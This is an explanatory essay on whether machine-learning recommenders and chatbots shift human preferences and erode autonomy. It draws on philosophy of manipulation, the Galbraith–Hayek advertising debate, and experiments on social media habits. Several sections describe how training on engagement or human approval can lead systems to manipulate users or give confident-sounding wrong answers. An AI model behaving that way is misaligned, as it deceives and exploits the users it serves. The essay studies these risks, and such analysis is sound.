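# Whether Machine Learning Systems Can Shape Human Preferences and Limit Human Agency

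## What it means for a system to change what people want

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to data until it does a task well, instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Such programs choose much of what people read, watch and buy online, and as chatbots they answer questions and give advice. Some researchers argue that these programs, like advertising and mass media before them, can change what people want and weaken people's control over their own choices. Others doubt that the effect is large, or that it differs in kind from the influence that friends, schools and shops have always had. The dispute draws on philosophy, economics, psychology and computer science, and much of it is about what the words mean.

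### An argument in four steps

The case for concern does not assume that anybody means harm. It runs as follows.

1. A system earns reward for how people respond to it, for instance for clicks, minutes watched or approving ratings.
2. What people want can change, and what the system shows them can change it.
3. Some of those changes bring in more reward than serving the wants that people already have.
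4. So a training process that favours whatever earns reward may produce a system that shapes people, although nobody chose that it should.

The first step concerns engineering, and readers can check it against how companies describe their products. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) starts from this step. It studies software whose reward depends on what a user does, and counts video games, news aggregators and fitness trackers as examples. The second step also needs evidence, mainly about degree. Tastes change, but how much a particular feed or chatbot adds to the change is an open question in each case.

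The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is that the system can change people and that doing so serves its objective better than catering to them as they are. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether this holds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a system has little to gain from changing people if it has little power over them, but will often have something to gain if it can influence them easily. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known claim that click-maximising algorithms make users more predictable concerns this step.

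The fourth step is an inference from the first three, and it holds only because it includes the word "may". If the first three are true and the training process is good enough to find the rewarding behaviour, a system may learn that behaviour. It does not follow that any actual system has learned it. A system's data may be too limited or its training too short, or it may have settled on some other behaviour that is rewarded nearly as much.

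### Behaviour, belief and preference

A person's preferences have changed if she ranks the same options differently given the same facts. For example, if a woman who takes the bus to work cycles during a week-long drivers' strike and then goes back to the bus, her behaviour has changed temporarily, but her beliefs and preferences have not. If she switches to cycling because a colleague shows her that it is ten minutes faster, her beliefs have changed, but she is still acting on her existing preference for getting to work quickly. If she comes to like cycling after some months, and would continue even if the bus became faster, her preferences have changed.

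Burr and colleagues use a standard model of choice that gives each of these changes its own place. In a situation *s*, a person picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

P is the probability she assigns to an outcome s′ if she takes the action, U is how much she values that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The strike removed one of her available actions. The colleague's information changed P, and the months of riding changed U.

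A log of her journeys looks the same in all three cases for as long as she keeps cycling. Economists often infer preferences from choices (revealed preferences), and the alternative is to ask people (stated preferences). Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) criticise both methods in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. People may answer dishonestly, or differently when the wording changes, and their choices reflect mistakes as well as wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed formally that observation cannot separate what a person prefers from how rational she is unless the observer adds normative assumptions. Franklin and colleagues also stress that people often do something first and come to like it later, as happened with the bicycle. If so, a system built only to change what people do can also change what they want.

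To judge whether a system has changed what a person wants, researchers need a baseline for comparison. What the person would have wanted without the system's influence is a more informative baseline than what they wanted before, because people also change with age, season and company. Researchers cannot observe what the person would have wanted, so they estimate it, usually from a group of similar people whom the influence did not reach.

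### Agency and autonomy

Agency is a person's capacity to form aims, choose among options and act effectively on the choice. Autonomy also requires that the person, on reflection, accept the beliefs and values behind the choice as their own. A gambler who plans his week, finds the money and gets to the casino on time has plenty of agency. Whether he has autonomy depends on whether, on reflection, he accepts his craving to gamble as his own.

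The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who notice sexist or racist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully a person's own when she endorses it from this higher level. This can be tested by asking people whether they stand behind what they want. But a long influence may change the higher-level desires too, so that the person endorses the result because of the influence. A recruit to a cult is glad of her new desires, just as someone who has come to like cycling is glad of hers. Philosophers discuss this difficulty under the headings of adaptive preferences and meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences).

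The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides the concepts slightly differently. It treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule made up of authenticity, which means having values and motives of one's own, and agency, which means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. In its account, both depend on competence, which is the understanding, planning and self-regulation a person needs to judge her reasons and carry out her plans. What the report calls authenticity is close to what Frankfurt's tradition calls autonomy.

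### How engineers train a recommender and a chatbot

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user. Arvind Narayanan describes how the large ones work in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A rough first filter cuts the available posts to a few hundred. A model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one (engagement is a measured response such as a like, a comment or time spent watching). The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first, after some adjustment for variety and other aims. As far as company statements and leaked documents show, Facebook's 2018 formula added up the predicted probabilities of each kind of response, using weights that engineers set by hand, and then adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watching time because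 ranking by clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. The model bases its predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos.

Engineers put almost no psychology into the ranking itself, which modestly supports the fourth step of the argument. Narayanan gives the example of advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that the software records a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and it does not record everyone else's disgust. Disgusting pictures can therefore spread without anyone deciding that they should. The example doesn't show a change in what anyone wants, though, because the curiosity was already there. The same essay gives a reason to doubt that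 such systems capture each user's tastes in detail. People engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The predictions work far better across large groups than for individuals.

A chatbot begins as a language model, which developers pre-train on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, until it predicts well how a text continues. In fine-tuning, they train it further on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries out answers and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a sample of answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgments, and the chatbot learns to score well on it. For mathematics and computer code, developers can instead reward answers that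 pass a check for correctness. Carroll and colleagues argue that both pre-training and training on human approval could lead to manipulation. The pre-training text includes novels and other writing in which people manipulate one another, and a model can imitate them. Training on approval may reward a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Whether this sort of influence counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have not settled on one. Most start by contrasting manipulation with persuasion, which gives a person reasons that she can weigh, and they test their definitions on everyday tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways Irving might try to get Tonya to do X instead of Y. He might nag her, threaten to sulk, play up something about Y that she fears, or make her doubt her own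 judgment so that she relies on his. An earlier edition of the entry includes doing her a small favour first so that she feels obliged, and acknowledges that people may disagree about whether every tactic on the list is manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she decides. The definition suits software, which people mostly use without thinking about how it works. Applied to manipulation in general, it would exclude Irving's sulk, which plenty of people would still call manipulation even though he announces it and Tonya sees what he is doing. A defender could classify open pressure as coercion instead, but coercion, on the usual definition, leaves a person only one acceptable option, and Tonya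 can still do Y and put up with a sulking friend.

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that she should not by the manipulator's own standards, such as fear of something he thinks harmless. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. The account has trouble with a salesman who frightens his customers because he has noticed that frightened customers sign, and who has no opinion on whether they ought to be afraid. He isn't leading them away from any standard he holds, yet it seems odd to say that he isn't manipulating them. A ranking model is more like this salesman than like a trickster. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's definition as influencer-centred because it depends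 on what the influencer intends, and a program may have no intentions in the ordinary sense.

A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. This fits sulking and nagging well, but it doesn't fit gaslighting. When Irving makes Tonya distrust her own judgment, she feels no pressure and may even be grateful for his advice.

The remaining account is that manipulation exploits a weakness. Gaslighting and clickbait both fit. But a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs also plays on fear without telling smokers anything new, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that such pictures are clearly manipulative. The account also misses manipulation that works through a person's sound reasoning. For example, a candidate who does not share his voters' faith might quote scripture in his speeches so that they believe he does. He manipulates them even though they draw a sensible conclusion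 from the evidence he gives them.

Researchers who classify actual conversations tend not to define manipulation by a single essential feature. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot dialogues, lists hiddenness, exploited vulnerability and the targeting of individuals as marks of manipulation, but does not require a case to show all three. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as often covert, but does not require it to be. This approach is sensible for measurement, but it means two studies can report different amounts of manipulation simply because they counted different things.

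### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions on which definitions differ, rather than adding a fifth definition. They do this while considering systems whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to the reward. If a path runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state. For example, a recommender that picks one post a day has no incentive to change the user's tastes for tomorrow if its training counts only the response to today's post. If its training also counts all later responses, it can increase its reward by picking a post today that makes the user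 more responsive tomorrow. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. The system may never learn to act on the incentive, while a program with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance, and a chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour from its training text.

Carroll and colleagues define intent so that a system can satisfy the condition without having a mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how that behaviour affects some objective. A chess program that gives up a rook to win the queen four moves later does this. For less obvious cases, they draw on Zachary Kenton and colleagues' test of whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a recommender steers people into long video series because viewers who start one tend to keep watching. Researchers then change a set of simulated viewers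 so that starting a series no longer makes them likely to continue. If the recommender stops showing the series, it had been showing them because of their effect on viewers, and it satisfies the condition. A chatbot does not satisfy it if it flatters because its training text was full of flattery and keeps flattering when this starts to reduce the approval it gets. Neither does a recommender that showed the series once while trying out options at random.

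Much then depends on what counts as "the system". A ranking model with frozen settings may not adapt to anything over an afternoon. But if the system also includes the company's routine of retraining the model on fresh data and keeping the versions that earn more, it does adapt, and it could pass a test that the model alone fails. Outsiders can rarely run the test on a commercial product, and even engineers with full access cannot simply inspect a language model to find out what it represents about the effects of its words. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system as having intent does not make its designers any less responsible.

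Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, though the example of the sulking friend casts doubt on this. Awareness can also be partial. A user may know that software orders her feed but not what the ordering is meant to achieve. Asking her what she knows is of limited help, because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

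Defining harm also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. But "without" a recommender could mean a chronological feed, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and whether the recommender counts as harmful can depend on the choice. It is also strange to treat what people would have become on their own as the healthy standard if they would have drifted towards more extreme politics. Some researchers avoid judging harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would make a tutoring program manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises so that pupils learn the most, even though the program is useful only because it changes what they believe.

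### How software steers its users

Burr and colleagues classify influence by which part of the user's decision it affects. Coercion limits the actions available to the user, as when a viewer cannot skip a promotional video. Deception changes what the user expects from an action, as when a headline misrepresents what is in the article. They call everything else persuasion, using the word to cover much more than giving reasons, and divide it into trading and nudging. In trading, the software offers something that benefits both sides, such as a relevant article in return for a click. In nudging, it uses the user's biases and rules of thumb to influence her, which can help her, as some fitness trackers do, or work against her.

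All of these leave the user's wants unchanged. Burr and colleagues distinguish them from what they call second-order effects, in which long interaction changes the user herself. It can change her beliefs (P in the formula), as when repeated exposure to certain content alters her idea of what most people think. It can also change her values (U), as in behavioural addiction. These effects may arise without anyone intending them, because the user and the software both learn from rewards and can reinforce each other. The paper is conceptual and reviews existing techniques, so it shows how such changes could happen but not how often they do. It also shows how even trading can go wrong, because software that observes only clicks learns what makes people click but cannot distinguish clicks that express a need from those that express a weakness.

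A preference shift, strictly speaking, is a change in U alone. Much of what critics call manipulation, including clickbait and deceptive advertising, changes people's actions or beliefs but not U. The cyclist's new taste, however, changed U without any manipulation. Evidence that a system manipulates people therefore does not by itself show that it shifts their preferences, or vice versa.

### Five questions for any case

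Autonomy is no easier to define than manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction. They say this makes effects on autonomy hard to observe, as do the practical difficulty of assessing it and poor access to real conversations. The studies they collect measure parts of it. In one, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6 per cent three months after they began working with AI support. In another, with 666 participants, heavier users of AI tools rated themselves lower on habits of critical thinking, a correlation that could run in either direction. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. These effects could all occur without any change in what people want.

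Without an agreed definition, a single verdict on whether a system "undermines autonomy" means little. Five narrower questions get further, because evidence can bear on each of them separately:

1. What changed: what people do, what they believe, or what they want?
2. Compared with what: their earlier selves, or the people they would have become without the system, and with what in its place?
3. By which route did the change come: through reasons, fewer options, deception, pressure, a weakness, or the slow work of habit?
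4. Was anyone or anything aiming at the change, whether a designer, an advertiser or a system that meets the condition of intent, or was it a by-product?
5. Does the person endorse the change, and could she undo it if she did not?

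## Advertising and the dispute over manufactured wants

The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Affluent Society*, argued that producing consumer goods also creates many of the wants those goods satisfy. He called this the dependence effect and concluded that satisfying such wants is poor evidence that a society is better off. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who defended free markets, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). Both men argued mostly from examples and logic. Economists have since measured how some kinds of advertising affect sales, which helps resolve part of the dispute.

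### The dependence effect

Galbraith attacked the belief that a rich country should keep treating the production of goods as its most urgent task. Economists accepted that a person's tenth loaf of bread is worth less to him than his first. But they refused to compare the satisfaction he got from bread when he was poor with the satisfaction he gets from cable television now that he is rich, because his wants have changed. This let them assume that new goods meet wants as pressing as the old ones did.

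Galbraith thought this defied common sense but admitted that nobody could disprove it, so he asked where the wants came from. Suppose demons visit a man every morning and fill him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. It would make sense to help him find shirts and pots. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirs them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. The argument behind the story has three steps:

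1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants that the goods satisfy.
2. Production itself creates a substantial part of those wants.
3. For that part, satisfying the want cannot justify the production, because without the production there would have been no want.

Galbraith gives two routes for the second step. One is imitation, in which people want what they see their neighbours have. Here he draws on John Maynard Keynes, who thought the desire to keep up with or outdo others might have no limit. The other is advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, Galbraith says, is to create desires that did not exist before. Companies plan their spending on creating demand for a product alongside their spending on making it. By 1987, according to a later edition of the book, American advertisers were spending about $110 billion a year, though Galbraith did not attribute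 all of it to creating wants.

Galbraith objected to satisfying wants only when the process that satisfies them also creates them. He wrote that a society could have an admirable case for satisfying wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins. Econlib, an economics reference site, points out that the book was not an attack on showy or frivolous consumption, though many readers took it for one.

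Galbraith cautiously concludes that economists can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, since they may be equally well off at a lower one. He also makes the stronger claim that the part of output that depends on contrived demand would have no value at all without advertising. Galbraith wanted the country to spend more on schools, streets and parks, and the stronger claim helped his case more because it implied that people could give up some private goods and lose nothing.

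### Hayek's reply

Hayek accepts Galbraith's premise and extends it. He says our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. If wants were unimportant because they are learned, nearly everything people value in a civilisation would be unimportant.

He then applies Galbraith's argument to literature. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and Hayek says his taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry, and employ writers to help. By Galbraith's reasoning, a taste that a pupil has only because of a teacher's efforts would have no value. Hayek thinks this is absurd, so he concludes that the social origin of a want is no evidence against its importance.

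Hayek also criticizes Galbraith's wording. Saying that wants "depend on" production, or are its "fruits", suggests that producers determine what people want without stating it outright. Hayek thinks producers only influence it. Each producer tries to make consumers like his product, but his success also depends on what his competitors do and on everything else that affects consumers, above all the example of other consumers. The producers' uncoordinated efforts are one part of the environment in which people form their tastes, and each person still chooses among the competing offers. Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, but he denies that any producer can.

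Hayek adds that even foolish spending would not prove Galbraith's larger point. He recalls people in Europe who went without enough food so they could dress respectably. Their choice may have been misguided, but it did not show that they had more income than they could use well. People whom a salesman talks into a bad purchase may likewise have serious unmet needs. Hayek suspects that Galbraith is offering a scientific-looking excuse for making people spend their incomes on purposes he approves of.

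### What survives of each argument

The literature example refutes the strong form of the dependence effect, because it shows that a want can come entirely from other people and still be worth having. Galbraith is also wrong to claim, in support of the effect, that people never need to be told about urgent needs. He says that a hungry man does not need an advertising agency to tell him to eat. But a man with dangerously high blood pressure usually feels nothing, and a health campaign may have to persuade him that he needs treatment.

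The cautious form of Galbraith's argument survives. A woman might be content with her kitchen until she leafs through a catalogue of new ones. She becomes dissatisfied, saves for two years, buys a new kitchen and is content again. She is much better off than on the day before she bought it, but compared with the day before she saw the catalogue, she may have gained nothing and lost two years' savings. Her purchase shows only that she wanted the kitchen when she paid for it. Economists who infer welfare from purchases measure her gain from the day before she bought the kitchen, and Galbraith was right that they need to defend that choice.

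Unlike this woman, Hayek's reader of Jane Austen would probably say that the novels have made her life richer. The fact that she learned the taste from other people doesn't show that it did, because people also learn from others to want cigarettes. So Hayek shows that learned wants can be valuable, but not that satisfying them generally leaves people better off than if they had never learned them.

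Hayek is right that an individual company cannot determine what people want. Galbraith recalls in his 1998 introduction that the Edsel, a car that Ford launched with great effort and the public would not buy, became a standard textbook reply to him. But the dependence effect does not require any one company to succeed. Many companies, each with a small influence, could together lead people to want more and more goods, and Hayek grants that their joint efforts help to shape tastes. Competition among them doesn't obviously cancel out that influence. Car makers advertise against one another, but few advertisers with budgets of that size urge people to work less or use the public library. The size of the joint influence is an empirical question.

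### What field experiments find

The effect of a single campaign is hard to measure, as Lewis and Rao (2013) show in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*. Randall Lewis was then at Google and Justin Rao at Microsoft, and both had earlier worked at Yahoo, where much of the research took place. They analysed 25 online experiments, on which large American retailers and financial firms had spent a total of $2.8 million. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a group that could see the advertisements or to a control group. In 19 experiments, retailers supplied data on individual customers' purchases, mostly in physical shops. The other six counted new accounts at financial firms. The median campaign reached over a million people.

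Even so, the results were very imprecise, and a typical campaign shows why. It costs 14 cents per person and runs for about two weeks, during which the average person spends $7 at the retailer. If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar as gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 per cent return. That is a 5 per cent rise in sales, but purchases vary enormously from person to person, with a standard deviation of $75. Most people buy nothing in a given fortnight and a few spend hundreds of dollars. The share of the variation in sales that this successful campaign would explain is

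R² = ¼ · (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.000005

or about five parts in a million. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect about three times out of four.

Across the 25 experiments, the median confidence interval for the return on spending was about 100 percentage points wide. Ten were large enough to distinguish reliably between a campaign that broke even and one that did nothing, but only three could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. Profitable and useless advertisements often produce similar data, so these figures do not show that the advertisements failed.

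Comparisons without random assignment are worse, and can make advertising look far more powerful than it is, because advertisers aim at people who are likely to buy anyway. Suppose an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each sale it causes brings in $30 of profit. It pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the targeted viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than other people, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the advertisement needs to break even. Lewis and Rao give the example of an executive at comScore, a company that measures online audiences, who compared people who had seen advertisements with people who had not and reported a 300 per cent improvement.

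### What television data find

For television there are estimates across many brands. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 well-known American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, from 2010 to 2014. They combined weekly sales in 12,671 shops with records of how many households in each local television market saw each brand's advertisements. The basic model, leaving out the controls, is

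log(Q) = β · log(1 + A)

Q is the quantity sold in a shop in a week. A is the stock of advertising from the past year, in which this week's advertisements count in full and the weight falls by 10 per cent for each week further back. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1 per cent.

The companies did not assign this advertising at random, so Shapiro and colleagues relied on how companies buy it. Companies buy up to 80 per cent of television advertising well in advance, often in bulk, and the price and supply of the remaining slots vary by place. The exact week and amount of advertising in a given city are therefore partly accidental. The model removes lasting differences between shops, seasonal patterns and changes common to the whole country in a given month, and estimates β from what is left. As a check, the researchers compared counties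 on either side of the borders between television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. The results were almost the same.

The median β was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a company that doubled its advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate could not be distinguished from zero. A lack of data does not seem to explain this, since the estimates were even closer to zero for the brands measured most precisely. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported averages above 0.15, perhaps because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Randomised cable television experiments from the 1980s, which are less open to that problem, had found 0.05 for established products.

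Most of this advertising seems to lose money. If manufacturers keep 30 per cent of the retail price, the median brand earned back about 43 cents in gross profit for each dollar it spent on its whole advertising schedule. Only about a third of brands did better with their schedule than they would have with no advertising, although the estimates are uncertain for more than half of them. More than 80 per cent of brands lost money on a given week's advertising, with advertising in all other weeks unchanged. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that marketing managers may have inherited a mistaken belief that advertising works, or may fear for their jobs if someone shows that it doesn't.

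### From one brand to a whole industry

These findings favour Hayek on the power of individual sellers. A company that doubles its advertising and sells 1 per cent more is not determining what people want. The findings are much weaker evidence on Galbraith's claim about production as a whole, because the studies compare only slightly different amounts of advertising for a single brand.

In Lewis and Rao's experiments, the control group still saw ads from all other advertisers. Lewis and Rao estimate that even an intense campaign takes up only about 2 per cent of the attention that the people it targets give to advertising. An experiment that removes one campaign therefore cannot show what people would want if they had grown up with very little advertising.

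The television study has a similar limit. If years of soft-drink advertising had led people across a country to expect a sweet drink with dinner, the change would be similar in every city, and the model would remove it along with other national trends. Shapiro and colleagues also hold competitors' advertising constant when they calculate returns. Their estimates of how the leading rival's advertisements affect a brand's sales centre on zero but vary widely in both directions. That could happen if some advertisements take customers from rivals while others bring new customers to the whole category, and only the second kind would add to what people want overall.

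Both studies also mostly concern familiar companies and products. Galbraith held that much of the creation of wants happens when a new product is launched, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to launches. Sales can also rise without any change in preferences, since an advertisement may only inform or remind shoppers.

Total advertising spending does not settle the matter either. Lewis and Rao calculate that American advertising would have to generate $3,500 to $5,500 of extra sales per household each year to pay for itself. Even that would not show that households wanted more things overall, because the extra sales include those that one company takes from another. And if companies are overspending, as the television results suggest, the real effect may be much smaller.

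None of this is evidence that the industry as a whole does shape wants. Better evidence would come from comparing places that removed advertising for a whole class of goods with similar places that did not. Galbraith sat on a commission that did something similar by ending most roadside advertising in Vermont. He reports that the state became more beautiful and attracted more tourists, but does not say whether residents came to want fewer things.

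### Competition and exploited weakness

Galbraith and Hayek both discuss what producers try to do. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition can lead to exploitation whatever producers intend. They define "phishing" as getting people to do something that serves the seller's interests but not their own, and a "phool" as someone who falls for it.

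Akerlof and Shiller compare the market to supermarket checkout lines, which stay about equally long because shoppers quickly join any line that looks shorter. Competition likewise leads businesses to quickly take up any unused opportunity for profit, whether it comes from giving people what is good for them or from exploiting their ignorance or lack of self-control. One of the book's examples is Cinnabon, a chain that sells large, very sweet cinnamon rolls in places such as airports and shopping centres, where people walking past can smell them. They argue that if Cinnabon's founders had not thought of this, someone else would have done something similar.

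The sellers need not wish anyone harm. Suppose two bakers bid for the same site in an airport. One sells modest buns and the other enormous ones that many customers regret buying. If the enormous buns earn more, the second baker can pay a higher rent and gets the site. Both bakers may believe they are giving people a treat. Consumers' freedom to choose among competing offers is therefore less reassuring than Hayek thought, since the offers that survive may all exploit the same weakness.

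Unlike Galbraith's argument, this one does not require anyone's wants to change. The traveller who buys the bun liked sugar before she reached the airport. But Akerlof and Shiller do need a way to tell a weakness from an ordinary taste, because a traveller who enjoys her bun and does not regret it has not obviously lost anything. They deal with this partly by concentrating on results that nobody could want, such as ruined health or debts that people cannot repay. The book gathers cases and earlier research that make the mechanism plausible, but it does not measure how much of the economy works this way. Competition also rewards some sellers who help people resist temptation, and Akerlof and Shiller credit regulators, consumer groups and conscientious businesses with limiting the damage.

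Competition selects for such sellers more strongly when they can quickly find out what is profitable. Sellers often cannot find this out for advertising. Lewis and Rao argue that poor information leaves little selective pressure on how much companies advertise, and they found that otherwise similar companies in the same industry spend very different amounts. A baker, by contrast, can learn within a week whether a sweeter bun outsells the old one. Akerlof and Shiller's argument therefore probably applies more strongly to recipes, prices and shop locations than to the television commercials that worried Galbraith.

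## Social media use that people say they do not want

Akerlof and Shiller needed a way to tell a weakness from an ordinary taste, and the same problem arises with social media. A woman who chooses to open Instagram every evening and spends two hours on it may still say that she doesn't want to spend her evenings this way. Economists have tested such complaints with real money and found two reasons people can dislike the combined result of choices they make freely each day. Some people fail to keep to their own plans. Others could stop without much trouble, but everyone they know would keep using the app without them.

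### Separating habit from lack of self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. A product is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want more of it tomorrow. A person has a self-control problem if she uses more of it than she would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. Playing the piano may make a pianist want to play more, and she may be glad of it. A man may overeat at weddings and regret it, but attend too few to form a habit.

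The three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install a phone app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. The researchers assigned two treatments, a bonus and a limit, at random and independently of each other.

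The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 39 per cent. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. Since the payments had ended, the researchers attribute these later reductions to habit, meaning that people who had used the apps less came to want them less. Participants' beliefs might have changed instead, for instance if they learned during the paid weeks that they hardly missed Facebook. But they predicted their later use about correctly, which fits a habit they already knew about better than a surprising discovery.

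The limit treatment let people set a maximum daily time for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases a user who hit the limit could not override it immediately. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the last weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. A person who always does what she planned has no use for such a tool, since it can only take options away. The demand for limits is therefore evidence that people have self-control problems and are aware of them.

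People seemed to know about their habits but barely acted on that knowledge. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who took her habits into account would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down by only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully consider how today's use affects tomorrow's wants. Each decision to pick up the phone may look harmless to someone who ignores that effect.

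Habit also makes a lack of self-control more costly. Suppose for illustration that each extra minute of use in one period leads to half a minute more in the next. An initial excess of 22 minutes would then grow towards

22 + 11 + 5.5 + … = 44 minutes

Allcott and colleagues fitted a fuller model to their data and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a 31 per cent reduction. By the same estimate, people would have chosen the other 69 per cent of their use in advance.

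The 22 minutes were measured, while the 48 depend on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade. The participants had also volunteered for a study of screen time, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. The surveys helped them work out their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match, and the researchers suspect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

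### A product that its own users would abolish

A person with perfect self-control can still be stuck with an app she dislikes. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied what TikTok and Instagram are worth to American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Their summary of the work, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 students put a price on two ways of giving up the platforms for four weeks. In one, a student would deactivate her own account while others kept theirs. In the other, everyone would deactivate, including her.

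According to a brief on the working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users wanted $59 on average to quit TikTok while others stayed, and $47 to quit Instagram on the same terms. But they would pay $28 for everyone to quit TikTok, and $10 for everyone to quit Instagram. The same student can consistently give both answers about TikTok. Suppose a world in which nobody has TikTok is worth zero to her. She would pay $28 to get there, so the present is worth −$28 to her. Quitting alone would make her another $59 worse off, so being the only one without the app is worth −$87.

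| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| She and the others use it | −$28 | −$10 |
| The others use it and she does not | −$87 | −$57 |

She can only choose between the second row and the third, so she is right to stay. The other students put her in that position by using the app, and by staying she helps put them in it too. She gains $59 by staying, given that the others stay, and an economist who values TikTok in the standard way would record that as a benefit. But this comparison starts from a campus that TikTok has already changed, much as the buyer of a new kitchen looks better off if one starts counting after she has seen the catalogue.

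Users disagree more than the averages suggest. According to the brief, 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users are worse off because the product exists. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article about a 2024 version of the paper, gives 60 and 46 per cent. By either estimate, about half of Instagram's users are not worse off.

When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished everyone would lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out. This need not involve a change in preferences. A student who wants to know what her friends are talking about probably wanted that before TikTok existed, though she now has a different way to find out. Limiting only her own screen time would make her worse off, but a rule for the whole campus could help her. A private limit did, however, help participants in the study by Allcott and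 colleagues. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) reports the view of researchers at the University of New South Wales that people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. The evidence is compatible with both explanations, since the same student may fear missing out and also be unable to stop scrolling.

### Posts that people engage with and posts that they ask for

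Neither experiment looked at what the apps show, but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did so for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for two minutes or more. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, reporting what emotions each post expressed and aroused, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

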